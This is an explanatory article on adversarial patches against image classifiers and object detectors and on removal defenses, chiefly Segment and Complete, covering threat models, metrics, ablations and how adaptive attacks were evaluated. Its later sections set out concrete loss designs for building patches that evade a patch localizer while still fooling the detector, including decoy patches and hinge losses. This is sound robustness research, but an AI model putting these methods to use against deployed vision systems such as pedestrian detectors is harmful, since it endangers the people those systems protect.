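# Adversarial patches optimized to evade a known patch localizer

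## Patch attacks and the defenses that find and erase them

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker has optimized to make a computer-vision model fail. The model may be an image classifier, which gives one label to the whole image, or an object detector, which draws a box around each object and gives it a label and a confidence score. Patch attacks are one way to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause errors. Most research on adversarial examples lets the attacker change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. A patch attacker changes only a few pixels but can usually change them by any amount. This suits physical attacks, because a person can stick a printed square on a road sign but cannot adjust every pixel that a camera records.

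In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues gave an early demonstration of a patch attack. They photographed a banana on a table, and a standard classifier labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence.

Some defenses try to find the patch and erase it before the image reaches the model. An attacker who knows how the search works can design a patch to evade it, so a defense's value depends largely on how well it works against such an attacker.

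### How an attacker makes a patch

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, wrote the attacked image as

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the clean image, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. The mask m is an array of the same size, with a 1 wherever the patch lies and a 0 everywhere else. δ holds the patch's pixel values, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The first term sets the pixels under the patch to zero, the second puts the patch in their place, and x' is the resulting image. In their experiments the mask covered a 42 × 42 square of a 299 × 299 image, about 2% of the pixels. Attacks and defenses both still use the formula, including the attack in *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) and the defense in *CertMask* (2025).

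The perturbation budget ε limits how far each pixel value in the patch may move from a starting image. Patch attacks usually set ε = 1, which lets the attacker choose any value. A smaller ε keeps every pixel close to the starting image, and Brown and colleagues proposed a constraint of this kind for patches that have to look like something harmless.

To find a good δ, attackers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD). They need a loss L(f(x'), y), a number that grows as the protected model f gets further from the true label y. They start from some initial patch and repeat one update:

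δ ← Proj( δ + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L gives, for every pixel value in the patch, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same step α. Proj then returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted one, which for a per-pixel budget is clipping. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, this version increases the loss. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) ran 200 such updates with α = 0.01, enough for a pixel to cross the whole range from black to white twice.

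The attacker's choice of loss determines how the model fails. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen label. Karmon and colleagues built targeted attacks by raising the model's score for the target class while lowering its score for the original one. For object detectors, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguish hiding attacks from appearing attacks in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a benchmark of eleven defenses. A hiding attack lowers the detector's confidence in a real object until the detector drops the box, while an appearing attack makes the detector report the patch itself as an object.

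Karmon and colleagues first optimized each patch for one image at one position, and moving the patch by a single pixel brought the original label back. They then drew a random position and a random image from a set of 100 at every update, which produced universal patches that work across scenes. With pixel values inside the normal image range, these patches made the chosen label the top prediction in 74.1% of trials on images not used in the optimization. Brown and colleagues also randomized rotation and scale, because an attacker can't control the angle from which a camera will see a sticker.

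Universal patches are more practical for attackers, who cannot reprint a sticker for every video frame, but image-specific patches are a harder test of a defense. Liu and colleagues call the image-specific patch strictly stronger. Any universal patch is also a candidate in the search for the best patch for one image, so a successful search finds a patch that is at least as effective. Scores from the two kinds of test are therefore not directly comparable.

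### One image through a removal defense

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) still describes it as a prevailing approach to find the patch and then mask or repaint it. This pipeline is a removal defense, and the component that finds the patch is its localizer.

For example, a pedestrian in a street photograph might wear a printed patch on the chest so that an unprotected detector misses them. Before the detector runs, the localizer gives every pixel in the photograph a score. If the localizer is a patch segmenter, a network trained to locate patches, the score is its estimate of the probability that the pixel belongs to a patch. The defense creates a mask, M̂, with a 1 for each pixel that scores above a detection threshold and a 0 for every other pixel. Liu and colleagues set this threshold at 0.5. Some defenses then enlarge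 the mask in case the localizer found only part of the patch.

The defense then fills in the marked pixels. The simplest method computes x' ⊙ (1 − M̂), which turns them black. Other defenses inpaint the region with plausible generated content. The protected model, which needs no retraining, then receives the cleaned image. With the black fill, the pedestrian has a black square on the chest, but the model may now report a person.

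Erasing the patch can restore predictions well outside it. Liu and colleagues point out that object detectors use context from across the image, so a small patch can disrupt predictions for objects some distance away.

*Concept-Based Masking* (2025) states the aim as f(D(x')) = f(x), where D is everything the defense does to the image before it reaches the model. The model f should give the same answer on the cleaned image as on the original. A mask that is too small leaves working patch pixels in place, while one that is too large removes evidence the model needs. In tests with printed patches, Zheng and colleagues found that PAD, one of the stronger defenses in their digital tests, removed the patches but also tended to mistake people for patches and erase them, which makes it of little use for pedestrian detection.

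Localizers also differ in where their scores come from. A patch segmenter learns from images with the patch already marked. Other localizers measure a property that their designers chose in advance. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), by Naseer, Khan and Porikli, measures how sharply neighboring pixels differ. This approach needs no training examples, but ordinary texture can have the same property. According to *Jujutsu* (2021), preset thresholds of this sort also flag many benign images.

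A trained segmenter is a neural network like the protected model, so an attacker can compute how each patch pixel affects its output and lower that output with the same method used to fool the protected model. To get past a fixed test, however, the patch has to lose the property the test checks for, which may also make it less effective against the protected model.

### What the attacker knows

In this setting, the attacker has the protected model, the localizer's weights, the detection threshold and the fill rule. They can run the complete defense on their own computer as often as they like, but they cannot alter either network or change pixels outside the mask m.

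Assuming that the attacker knows the patch localizer is standard practice in security. Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay safe even when the enemy knows how it works, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies it to defenses of this kind. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower minimum, under which a compelling threat model should at least grant the attacker knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to query the model. A real attacker may well not know everything about the defense, but a car's safety should not depend on a defense that works only while its design stays secret.

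*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) classifies adversaries by what they know about the defense. A perfect-knowledge adversary knows the detection scheme and its parameters. A limited-knowledge adversary knows the scheme and how its designers trained it, but does not have the trained detector. A zero-knowledge adversary does not know that a detector exists, and optimizes against the protected model alone. For patches, the zero-knowledge case is the non-adaptive attack, while an adaptive attack also uses knowledge of the defense.

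Many evaluations lead with non-adaptive attacks, but high scores on these are weak evidence of how a defense would perform against an attacker who knows the localizer. The non-adaptive loss doesn't penalize a patch for being easy to find. If PGD happens to produce garish, noisy squares, a localizer will catch them, and the test shows only that patches are conspicuous when they aren't optimized to avoid detection.

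*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) measured how much accuracy classifiers lose when an attack takes their defense into account. One defense, local gradient smoothing, dampens regions where pixel values change sharply. Against 42 × 42 patches, classifiers protected by it kept 78% accuracy when the attack ignored the defense, but only 14% when the attack accounted for the smoothing. With 60 × 60 patches, accuracy fell from 71% to 3%. A second defense, digital watermarking, covers regions that have an unusually strong influence on the classifier's output. Accuracy with this defense fell from 56% to 13% against 42 × 42 patches. The attacks caused these drops even though they could place patches only in the corners of the image.

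Even an adaptive test can be too weak. Naseer and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on local gradient smoothing and reported that the defense resisted it better than the alternatives did, but Chiang and colleagues then broke the defense with a more direct attack. Such failures are common. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined from leading conferences, although nearly all had been adaptively evaluated by their own developers. That work was not specific to patches, but the same caution applies to patch defenses, because an adaptive score reflects only the best attack tried so far and will fall if someone finds a better one.

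### Measuring the protection that remains

Several of the usual measures use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for regions that do not overlap to 1 for identical regions. Evaluators commonly count a detector's box as correct when it has the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box.

Average precision (AP) builds on that rule. The evaluator sorts all the detector's boxes for one class by confidence and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP averages the precision over the range of recall, so it falls when the detector misses real objects or reports ones that aren't there. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. Higher AP and mAP are better for the defender.

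Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its goal. The rate depends heavily on how success is defined. For printed patches meant to produce a false object, Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the detector reported the target class with confidence above 0.30 and an IoU of at least 0.10 with the patch. A lower confidence threshold would raise the rate without any change in the attack.

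IoU also measures how well a localizer's mask fits the true patch. The mask IoU is TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of patch pixels the localizer marked, FP is the number of ordinary pixels it marked by mistake, and FN is the number of patch pixels it missed. How well a defense protects a model has to be measured separately, at the model's output. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. Perhaps erasing part of a patch is often enough to stop it from working.

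The question for an informed attacker is how much of the original benefit is left, and one ratio captures this, the surviving gain:

surviving gain = (adaptive score − undefended score) / (non-adaptive score − undefended score)

In a hypothetical example, a patch cuts an undefended detector's AP to 20. A removal defense raises it to 60 against a non-adaptive attack, a gain of 40 points, but only to 30 against an adaptive one, a gain of 10. The surviving gain is therefore 10/40, or 0.25. A value of 1 means that knowing the defense did not help the attacker, 0 means that the defense gives no benefit against the adaptive attack, and a negative value means that it lowers AP further.

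The ratio should always be reported with the raw scores. A defense that raises AP from 20 to 24, and keeps it at 23 under adaptive attack, has a surviving gain of 75% but is close to useless.

A patch that must also evade a localizer often does less damage to the protected model, because the attacker gives up some strength for stealth. If the evading patch in the example leaves the undefended detector with an AP of 28 instead of 20, the defense contributed only 2 of the final 30 points, and the surviving gain is 2/40, or 5%. The other 8 points came from the weakness of the patch. The undefended score in the numerator should therefore come from the same evading patch if that score has been measured. Otherwise, the ratio probably overstates the defense's surviving gain.

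## Segment and Complete: a trained localizer and its authors' own attack

Segment and Complete (SAC) is a removal defense for object detectors that Liu and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2022. A patch segmenter marks suspicious pixels, a second step enlarges the mask to whole squares, and the detector receives the image with those squares painted black. Liu and colleagues also attacked SAC with full knowledge of its design, and in their main test it kept about 97% of its benefit. But Zheng and colleagues later repeated their attack on SAC's original weights and found the defense easy to bypass.

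SAC has become a common target for new attacks, partly because anyone can download its code and weights. This also makes an attacker who holds the localizer's weights realistic. *PBCAT* (2025), which proposes a way of training detectors to resist physical attacks, used the released weights for adaptive attacks. SAC is also practical, since it was the fastest of nine defenses in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, at 44 milliseconds per image, and it left the detection of people in clean photographs unchanged.

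### Training the segmenter

The segmenter is a small U-Net with 16 filters in its first layer. A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks an image to extract broad features, then expands them back to full size to give a value for every pixel. SAC marks a pixel if the segmenter's probability p for it is above 0.5.

Liu and colleagues first trained the network on patches they had made in advance. For each dataset they ran a non-adaptive attack on the detector and saved 55,000 attacked images, each with a 100 × 100 patch. Because they had placed the patches themselves, they knew the correct mask M for every image. The network learned by reducing the binary cross-entropy, summed over all pixels:

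L = −Σ [ M · log p + (1 − M) · log(1 − p) ]

The loss is large when the network assigns a low patch probability to a patch pixel or a high one to an ordinary pixel. During training, each attacked image had a 30% chance of being replaced by its clean original, which taught the network not to mark patches in images without them.

Such training covers only patches that were not designed to evade a segmenter. Liu and colleagues therefore added a stage called self-adversarial training. For each image, PGD searches for a patch that raises the segmenter's own loss L, and the network then learns to mark that patch correctly. The search ran for 200 steps of size 0.01, and training gave attacked images 70% of the weight and clean ones 30%. This stage doesn't use the detector, so the same segmenter can protect different detectors, and the search takes little compute because the U-Net is much smaller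 than a detector. One pass over COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs, took about eight hours on ten GPUs. When Liu and colleagues trained the detector itself on attacked images, each of ten passes took about 32 hours. The patches in self-adversarial training are in one respect harder for the segmenter than a real attacker's, because they only have to evade the segmenter, not harm the detector as well.

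### Completing a partial mask

An attacked segmenter may find only part of a patch, and the remaining pixels may still fool the detector. Shape completion is meant to recover the rest. It assumes the patch is a square of one of a few sizes (25, 50, 75, 100 or 125 pixels a side on COCO) and masks every such square that resembles the segmenter's output closely enough.

The measure of resemblance is the Hamming distance d, the number of pixels at which two masks differ. It counts patch pixels that the segmenter missed and ordinary pixels that it marked by mistake. For a square of side s, completion divides d by the square's area and compares the result with a tolerance γ:

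d(segmenter's mask, square) / s² ≤ γ

Every square that passes this test is a candidate, and the completed mask is the union of all candidates. If the segmenter's mask is within γ of the true patch, the true patch is one of the candidates, so the union contains all of it. No smaller mask would guarantee this, because any candidate might be the true patch.

A 100 × 100 patch has 10,000 pixels. With an illustrative γ of 0.5, the completed mask covers the whole patch as long as the segmenter is wrong on at most 5,000 pixels. If the segmenter marks exactly the top half of the patch and nothing else, it misses 5,000 pixels, so completion still masks the whole patch.

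Completion also masks more than the patch. The distance between the segmenter's mask and a candidate square equals the square's area plus the number of marked pixels, minus twice their overlap. In this example, 10,000 + 5,000 − 2 × overlap must not exceed 5,000, so the square has to contain all 5,000 marked pixels. The true patch meets this condition, as does the same square shifted upwards by up to 50 rows. Together these squares cover an area 100 pixels wide and 150 high, so completion blacks out 5,000 pixels of ordinary image above the patch. If the segmenter had missed one more patch pixel, no 100 × 100 square would have qualified and completion at that size would have masked nothing.

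*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) retrained SAC for scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and reported that the extra masking from completion hid too much of the image and made vehicles harder to detect afterward. That observation was based on example images, and the paper was promoting a rival defense.

A fixed γ is awkward to choose. If it is too low, completion returns nothing, while a high value blacks out large areas. At γ = 1 the whole image would go black even when the segmenter had marked nothing, because an empty mask differs from any square by exactly the square's area. Liu and colleagues therefore raise γ in up to fifteen rounds:

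γₜ = 1 − 0.9 × 0.7^(t−1)

The first three values are 0.10, 0.37 and about 0.56, and the last is about 0.994. The search stops at the first round where any square qualifies. If no square qualifies in any round, SAC treats the image as having no patch.

Liu and colleagues chose the numbers in this formula by testing 48 combinations on 200 validation images from xView, a dataset of overhead imagery. Under adaptive attack with 100 × 100 patches, mAP ranged from 12.1 to 17.9 across the combinations, and the one they adopted scored 17.5. Performance on clean images varied little.

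### Why the guarantee does not certify the defense

A certified defense has a proof that no patch within a stated threat model can defeat it. SAC's guarantee is weaker because it covers only the completion step, and only when the segmenter's mask is already within γ of the true mask. An adaptive attacker will try to push the mask away from the truth, and nothing limits how far the attacker can push it.

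The rising γ weakens the guarantee further, because the guarantee holds only for the γ at which the search stops. The search usually stops long before the last round, so it rarely reaches γ = 0.994, where the guarantee would be very strong. Suppose the segmenter marks a solid 25 × 25 block inside a 100 × 100 patch and misses the rest. In the first round, that block matches a 25 × 25 candidate perfectly, so the search stops and SAC masks the block plus a one-pixel margin, about 7% of the patch. The true patch differs from the segmenter's mask by 9,375 pixels, far more than the 1,000 that γ = 0.10 allows.

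A much worse mask can give a better outcome. If the segmenter marks only 62 pixels but they are spread evenly across the patch, no smaller square qualifies, so the search continues until its last round covers the whole patch. An attacker could in principle exploit this by leaving one small, conspicuous square for the segmenter to find and hiding the rest of the patch. This follows from the published formulas, but Liu and colleagues do not report an attack designed to do it.

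The detector can still make errors when the mask covers the patch perfectly. Liu and colleagues describe cases in which it mistook the black square for a television, and they note that such squares also resemble traffic lights and suitcases. These errors were more common on COCO, which includes those objects as classes. To prevent them, Liu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the detector on images with random black blocks. In other cases, the patch lay over an object, and masking the patch removed the object too. If the patch has replaced every pixel of an object, no method of filling the masked area can recover the lost pixels. Liu and colleagues report that SAC very rarely missed a patch completely.

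### The attack Liu and colleagues ran

To attack SAC with PGD, an attacker has to compute how each patch pixel affects the detector's loss through the U-Net, the completion step and the masking. The thresholds along the way prevent this because a threshold outputs either 0 or 1. A tiny change in its input almost always leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

Liu and colleagues got round this with a straight-through estimator, which applies the threshold as usual when computing the output but treats it as the identity function when computing the gradient. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the method to Geoffrey Hinton and calls it clearly biased. With a single layer of thresholds, the estimated gradient has the right sign, but with more layers the sign may be wrong. SAC has several thresholds in a row,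 and the PGD update uses only the gradient's sign, so some updates may move pixels in the wrong direction.

Liu and colleagues tested 1,000 images from each dataset, placing one square patch at a random position in each image. They used PGD to optimize a separate patch for each image, with 200 steps of size 0.01 and no limit on the patch's pixel values. The protected model was Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions likely to contain objects and then classifies each one. They repeated the test three times with new positions and averaged the mAP. The surviving gain in the last column is calculated from their scores.

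| Dataset and patch size | No defense | SAC, non-adaptive attack | SAC, adaptive attack | Surviving gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 75 × 75 | 19.8 | 45.7 | 43.6 | 92% |
| COCO, 100 × 100 | 14.4 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 97% |
| COCO, 125 × 125 | 9.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 95% |
| xView, 50 × 50 | 8.4 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 95% |
| xView, 75 × 75 | 7.1 | 23.6 | 23.0 | 96% |
| xView, 100 × 100 | 5.3 | 23.2 | 22.1 | 94% |

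On clean images, the detector scored 49.0 mAP on COCO and 27.2 on xView, with or without SAC. A 100 × 100 patch on COCO lowered the undefended detector's score by more than 34 points, but lowered the defended detector's score by only 5, even when the attacker knew about SAC. The smoothing and compression defenses in the same comparison lost most of their benefit under adaptive attack.

These percentages probably overstate how much of SAC's gain survives, because Liu and colleagues do not report how much damage the adaptive patches do to an undefended detector. If those patches left an undefended COCO detector at 30 mAP, for example, instead of 14.4, the surviving gain for 100 × 100 patches would be 46%.

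SAC performed similarly against two other attacks on COCO with 100 × 100 patches. It scored 43.5 against MIM, which adds momentum to the PGD updates, and 44.1 against DPatch, an earlier attack on object detectors. DPatch is the easier test, because even the undefended detector scored 29.1 against it. SAC also worked with a different detector, SSD, without retraining the segmenter. Against PGD patches of the same size, SSD with SAC scored 38.8, compared with 44.4 on clean images.

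Liu and colleagues also tried two refinements of the main attack. In the main attack, PGD passes gradients through the completion step but treats the rising γ as a fixed part of the defense. One refinement also estimated gradients through the search over γ. The other replaced one of the thresholds with a smooth approximation, so that gradients would reach only the squares that had caused a pixel to be masked. Both were meant to represent the defense more faithfully, but they generally made the attack weaker. With the final settings for γ, mAP was 1.1 to 2.7 points higher under the smooth version than under the main attack, while estimating gradients through γ changed mAP by about one point at most.

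Trying several attacks and reporting the strongest is good practice, and many defense papers do less. But these results suggest that the attack's success depends on how its gradients are approximated, and that Liu and colleagues had not found a particularly good approximation. A better one might lower the defense's score further.

### Where the robustness comes from

In an ablation, Liu and colleagues also ran the adaptive attack on incomplete versions of SAC. The scores below are for 100 × 100 patches.

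| Version | COCO mAP | xView mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter trained on pre-made patches | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| With self-adversarial training added | 40.5 | 15.4 |
| With shape completion added (full SAC) | 44.0 | 22.1 |

On COCO the plain segmenter gives little protection against an informed attacker. It raises mAP by 4.3 points, about as much as training the detector itself on attacked images, which reached 18.6 mAP and also reduced accuracy on clean images. The ablation has no scores for non-adaptive patches, but if the plain segmenter did about as well as full SAC against them, only 14% of that gain would remain against an informed attacker.

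*RADAP* (2023), a face recognition defense, also trained a U-Net to find patches and ran into the same weakness. The U-Net located non-adaptive patches well, but an adaptive attack exposed what the paper calls a critical vulnerability in relying on a single segmenter.

Self-adversarial training adds 21.8 points on COCO, almost three quarters of SAC's total improvement of 29.6. Shape completion, the only part with a guarantee, adds 3.5. SAC's strong COCO result therefore depends mainly on a neural network's learned resistance to attacks, which no proof covers. The network was also trained against an attack similar to the one in the main adaptive test. Both used PGD with 200 steps of size 0.01 and unrestricted pixel values, but the training attack targeted the segmenter's loss and the test attack targeted the detector's.

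On xView, by contrast, self-adversarial training adds only 4.3 points, less than the plain segmenter's 5.8, and shape completion adds the most, 6.7. With 50 × 50 patches, the plain segmenter adds the most, 8.4 points out of 16. Liu and colleagues do not explain why the datasets differ so much. The COCO ablation results don't carry over even to the second dataset in the same study, which matters to anyone using them to decide which part of SAC to keep.

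Completion also changed how the patches looked. Patches optimized against SAC without completion had noise spread over the whole square, but those optimized against the full defense had noise arranged in visible structures. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to fool the completion step. The change is good evidence that the estimated gradients carried some information about completion and that the attack had begun to adapt to it, even though the effect on mAP was small.

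### What the attack left untested

Every patch in the main test was a single square whose size was on the list that the completion step searched. Liu and colleagues also tested circles, rectangles, triangles, diamonds and ellipses, adding the segmenter's own mask to the completed one, and SAC still performed well. But those were all single solid shapes, and a patch in several pieces is a different problem for a method that looks for one square.

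The patch's position was also random. A real attacker can often choose where to put the patch, and the average over random positions is weak evidence about the worst one.

In almost all their tests, Liu and colleagues let the attacker set pixels to any value, as they had when training the segmenter. They tested smaller perturbation budgets only on xView, where SAC's performance fell as patches became harder to see. Dutta and Zhang later evaded SAC with nearly invisible patches. According to *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), natural-looking patches also defeat SAC, possibly because its training patches were all noise. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) retrained SAC on patches from two attack methods, AdvPatch and TC-EGA, and found that it recognized familiar patches well but generalized poorly to unfamiliar ones.

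The evidence from printed patches is limited. Liu and colleagues used APRICOT, a public collection of photographs of printed patches, and retrained a larger segmenter on part of it. On the 138 photographs they kept for testing, SAC reduced the targeted attack success rate from 7.97% (11 photographs) to 2.17% (3 photographs). The makers of the patches had optimized them against other detectors before SAC existed, so the test was not adaptive.

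A deeper limitation is that the attack used only the detector's loss at the end of the pipeline, with no separate term for evading the segmenter. This gives PGD poor guidance when the defense is working. Wherever SAC has masked a pixel, the detector receives black regardless of the patch's content, so the detector's loss provides no direct gradient for making that pixel more harmful. The only remaining gradient passes through the mask. Leaving completion aside, that gradient lowers the segmenter's score for a pixel if making the black square slightly brighter there would raise the detector's loss. If a brighter pixel would lower the loss, the gradient raises the segmenter's score instead, which makes the patch easier to find. A term that directly penalized the segmenter's score would push it down across the whole patch, even while the patch was fully masked.

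## How to make one patch fool both the model and the localizer

The attack on SAC backpropagated only the detector's loss through the whole defense. An attacker can also add a separate loss for the localizer. Liu and colleagues added shape completion because they expected attackers to target the segmenter. A localizer can fail in several ways, and each calls for a different loss.

### Three ways past a removal defense

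A patch can defeat the defense in three ways. The localizer may miss the patch, so all of it reaches the model. It may mark only part of the patch, leaving enough pixels to fool the model. Or it may mark pixels outside the patch, so the defense erases part of the image that the model needs for a correct prediction.

In the losses below, P is the set of patch pixels, pᵢ is the segmenter's estimated probability that pixel i belongs to a patch, and τ is the detection threshold. The attacker tries to maximize each loss.

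To keep the whole patch unmarked, the attacker can raise

J = L_model(f(x'), y) + λ · mean over P of log(1 − pᵢ)

The second term is zero when every patch pixel has probability 0, and it falls without limit as any pixel's probability approaches 1. The weight λ sets how much evasion matters compared with damage to the model. The model's loss is computed on the attacked image with nothing erased, because a patch that evades the localizer reaches the model intact. The attacker therefore gets a direct gradient for making the patch more harmful even while the localizer still marks all of it. The attack on SAC lacked this gradient.

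To sacrifice part of the patch, the attacker divides P into a decoy D, which the localizer may find, and a carrier C, which it must miss:

J = L_model(f(x' ⊙ (1 − m_D)), y) + λ · mean over C of log(1 − pᵢ)

The mask m_D is 1 on the decoy and 0 elsewhere. The model's loss is computed with the decoy already blacked out, so the attack cannot come to depend on pixels that will disappear. An attacker who wants the localizer to find the decoy can include a further term, the mean of log pᵢ over D, to reward detection. With one conspicuous square as the decoy, an attacker could use this method to search for the patch that SAC's formulas seem to permit.

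An attacker who can't predict which pixels the defense will erase can optimize the patch's average effect over many random erasures. He, Ma and colleagues (2024) used random image dropout in DorPatch, an attack that spreads a patch over the image and optimizes it to keep working when part of the patch is covered. This approach doesn't need the localizer's gradient, but the patch is harder to optimize because the pieces left after an erasure have to fool the model without the others.

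To provoke false marks, the attacker picks a set O of pixels outside the patch, for instance those that show a pedestrian, and raises

J = mean over O of log pᵢ

The attack's loss has no term for the model, because the defense itself erases the pedestrian. The attack works even if the localizer also finds the patch, since the defense computes its mask while the patch is still in the image, and erasing the patch afterward does not restore the pedestrian.

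The attacker can't change pixels in O, so this works only if the patch affects the localizer's scores beyond its own borders. A patch can usually do this to some extent, because a segmenter scores each pixel partly by its surroundings. A small convolutional network uses a limited window around the pixel, while some larger ones also use averages over the whole image. Later steps can spread the patch's effect further. In the earlier SAC example, a mask covering the top half of a patch led shape completion to black out 5,000 ordinary pixels above it.

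Lowering the detection threshold τ makes it harder for a patch to stay unmarked but easier to provoke false marks. Raising it does the opposite, so neither change solves the defender's problem.

### Why the segmenter's overall error is a poor target

It may seem simplest to maximize the loss that the segmenter was trained to reduce:

L_seg = − Σ over P of log pᵢ − Σ over all other pixels of log(1 − pᵢ)

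Raising the first sum lowers the scores of patch pixels, which helps the patch stay unmarked, while raising the second increases the scores of ordinary pixels, which provokes false marks. The attacker therefore pursues both kinds of failure at once, with no control over the balance between them. In a 640 × 480 photograph with a 100 × 100 patch, ordinary pixels outnumber patch pixels by about 30 to 1, and most of them may show nothing that matters, so a patch can raise L_seg by making the segmenter mark empty sky, without harming the detector.

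The two aims can also conflict. If the localizer marks a ring of ordinary pixels around a patch, a defense that enlarges its masks may cover patch pixels that the localizer missed.

Even the first sum on its own pushes hardest in the wrong place. A segmenter typically computes p from an unrestricted score z, called a logit, by p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Differentiating by z shows how strongly each loss pushes the logit of a patch pixel down:

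- raising −log p pushes with strength 1 − p
- raising log(1 − p) pushes with strength p

For a pixel to which the segmenter assigns a 99% probability of being part of the patch, the strengths are 0.01 and 0.99. For a pixel with a probability of 1%, they are 0.99 and 0.01. An attacker who maximizes the segmenter's error therefore focuses mostly on patch pixels that the segmenter already misses, and very little on the ones it still detects. Using log(1 − p), as in the losses above, corrects this.

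L_seg is still a reasonable loss for training a segmenter, as in SAC's self-adversarial training, because the defender wants to correct both missed patches and false marks. But withstanding an attack based on L_seg is weak evidence that the segmenter would withstand an attacker who tries to cause only one of these errors.

### Choosing the weight in a weighted sum

Staying unmarked is really a constrained problem, in which the attacker wants the largest L_model among patches that the localizer misses. If L_loc is a localizer loss that rises as detection falls, the problem is to maximize L_model subject to L_loc ≥ c, for some level c that counts as escape. The usual method is to add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ, which gives L_model + λ(L_loc − c). The constant −λc has no effect on the gradient, so the attacker follows the gradient of

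L_model + λ L_loc

A patch with only two adjustable values shows how much depends on λ. Suppose the step that most improves the attack on the model is (3, −4), and the step that most lowers detection is (0, 1). Increasing the second value would make the patch harder to detect but weaken the attack.

With λ = 1, the combined step is (3, −4) + (0, 1) = (3, −3). The second value still falls, so detection rises even though the loss penalizes it. With λ = 4, the step is (3, 0), and detection doesn't change.

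For small steps, the change in each loss is proportional to the dot product of the step with that loss's gradient, which is the sum of the products of their entries. Treating the two steps above as the gradients gives these values:

| λ | Combined step | Change in L_model | Change in L_loc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, −4) | 25 | −4 |
| 1 | (3, −3) | 21 | −3 |
| 4 | (3, 0) | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | (3, 1) | 5 | 1 |
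| 8 | (3, 4) | −7 | 4 |

Both losses improve only when λ is between 4 and 6.25. Below that range the patch becomes easier for the localizer to find, and above it the patch becomes less harmful. Even at λ = 4, the attack makes only 9/25 of the progress it would make if it ignored the localizer.

The useful range of λ shifts during optimization because both gradients change as the patch changes. It also differs between images, so an attacker who fixes one λ for a whole dataset will probably get some patches that fool the model but are detected, and others that evade detection but don't fool the model. Searching over λ for each image avoids some of these failures but requires running the attack several times.

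PGD's sign function causes another problem. At λ = 5, the combined step (3, 1) improves both losses, but PGD keeps only the signs and moves by (1, 1). This changes L_model by 3 − 4 = −1, which weakens the attack on the model. Scaling the combined gradient to a fixed length, instead of taking its signs, preserves the balance set by λ.

### A hinge that stops once the patch has escaped

A pixel only has to score below the detection threshold. Pushing its probability from 0.3 to 0.01 gains the attacker nothing, but log(1 − p) keeps rewarding it, possibly at the expense of the attack on the model. A hinge loss removes that reward:

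L_loc = − mean over P of max(0, zᵢ − z_τ + κ)

Here z_τ is the logit at the detection threshold, which is 0 when τ = 0.5, and κ is a safety margin. With τ = 0.5 and κ = 1, a pixel stops contributing to L_loc when its logit falls to −1, a probability of about 0.27. If every patch pixel is below that level, L_loc has no gradient and the whole update goes toward fooling the model. The penalty returns if an update raises a pixel back above that level.

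Without a margin, patch pixels would tend to settle right at the threshold, where rounding the image to 256 brightness levels could push some of them back over it. Printing and photographing a patch changes it far more than rounding does, so a physical attack would need a larger margin κ.

The hinge uses logits because probabilities saturate. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is about 0.0001 when p = 0.9999. A hinge on probabilities would therefore give almost no gradient for the pixels with the segmenter's most confident predictions.

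Averaging the penalty over the patch can also hide a failure. In the earlier SAC example, 62 marked pixels spread evenly over a 100 × 100 patch were enough for shape completion to mask all of it. The other 99.4% of the pixels were unmarked, so the average hinge penalty could be close to zero. Against a defense like this, the attacker should penalize the highest-scoring pixels more heavily, or use the maximum over the patch instead of the mean.

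Hinge and joint losses predate trained patch segmenters. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated all of them, mostly by writing a new loss to suit the detector. One detector flagged images that lay in sparsely populated regions of a network's feature space. Carlini and Wagner evaded it by adding a penalty that fell to zero once the image's estimated density was high enough. For neural-network detectors, they combined the classifier and detector into one network with an extra "adversarial" class, which scored highest whenever the detector flagged the image. An ordinary targeted attack on the combined network could therefore succeed only if it also evaded the detector.

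These detectors classified the image as a whole, while a patch segmenter classifies each pixel. Fooling a segmenter therefore involves thousands of conditions, but the attacker does not always have to meet all of them.

### Alternating steps and projection

An attacker can use one gradient at a time instead of adding the two. Before each update, the attacker checks whether the localizer marks the patch. If it does, the update aims to make the patch harder to detect; otherwise, it aims to fool the model. The attacker doesn't need to set a weight between the two objectives, because the number of updates for each adjusts to its difficulty.

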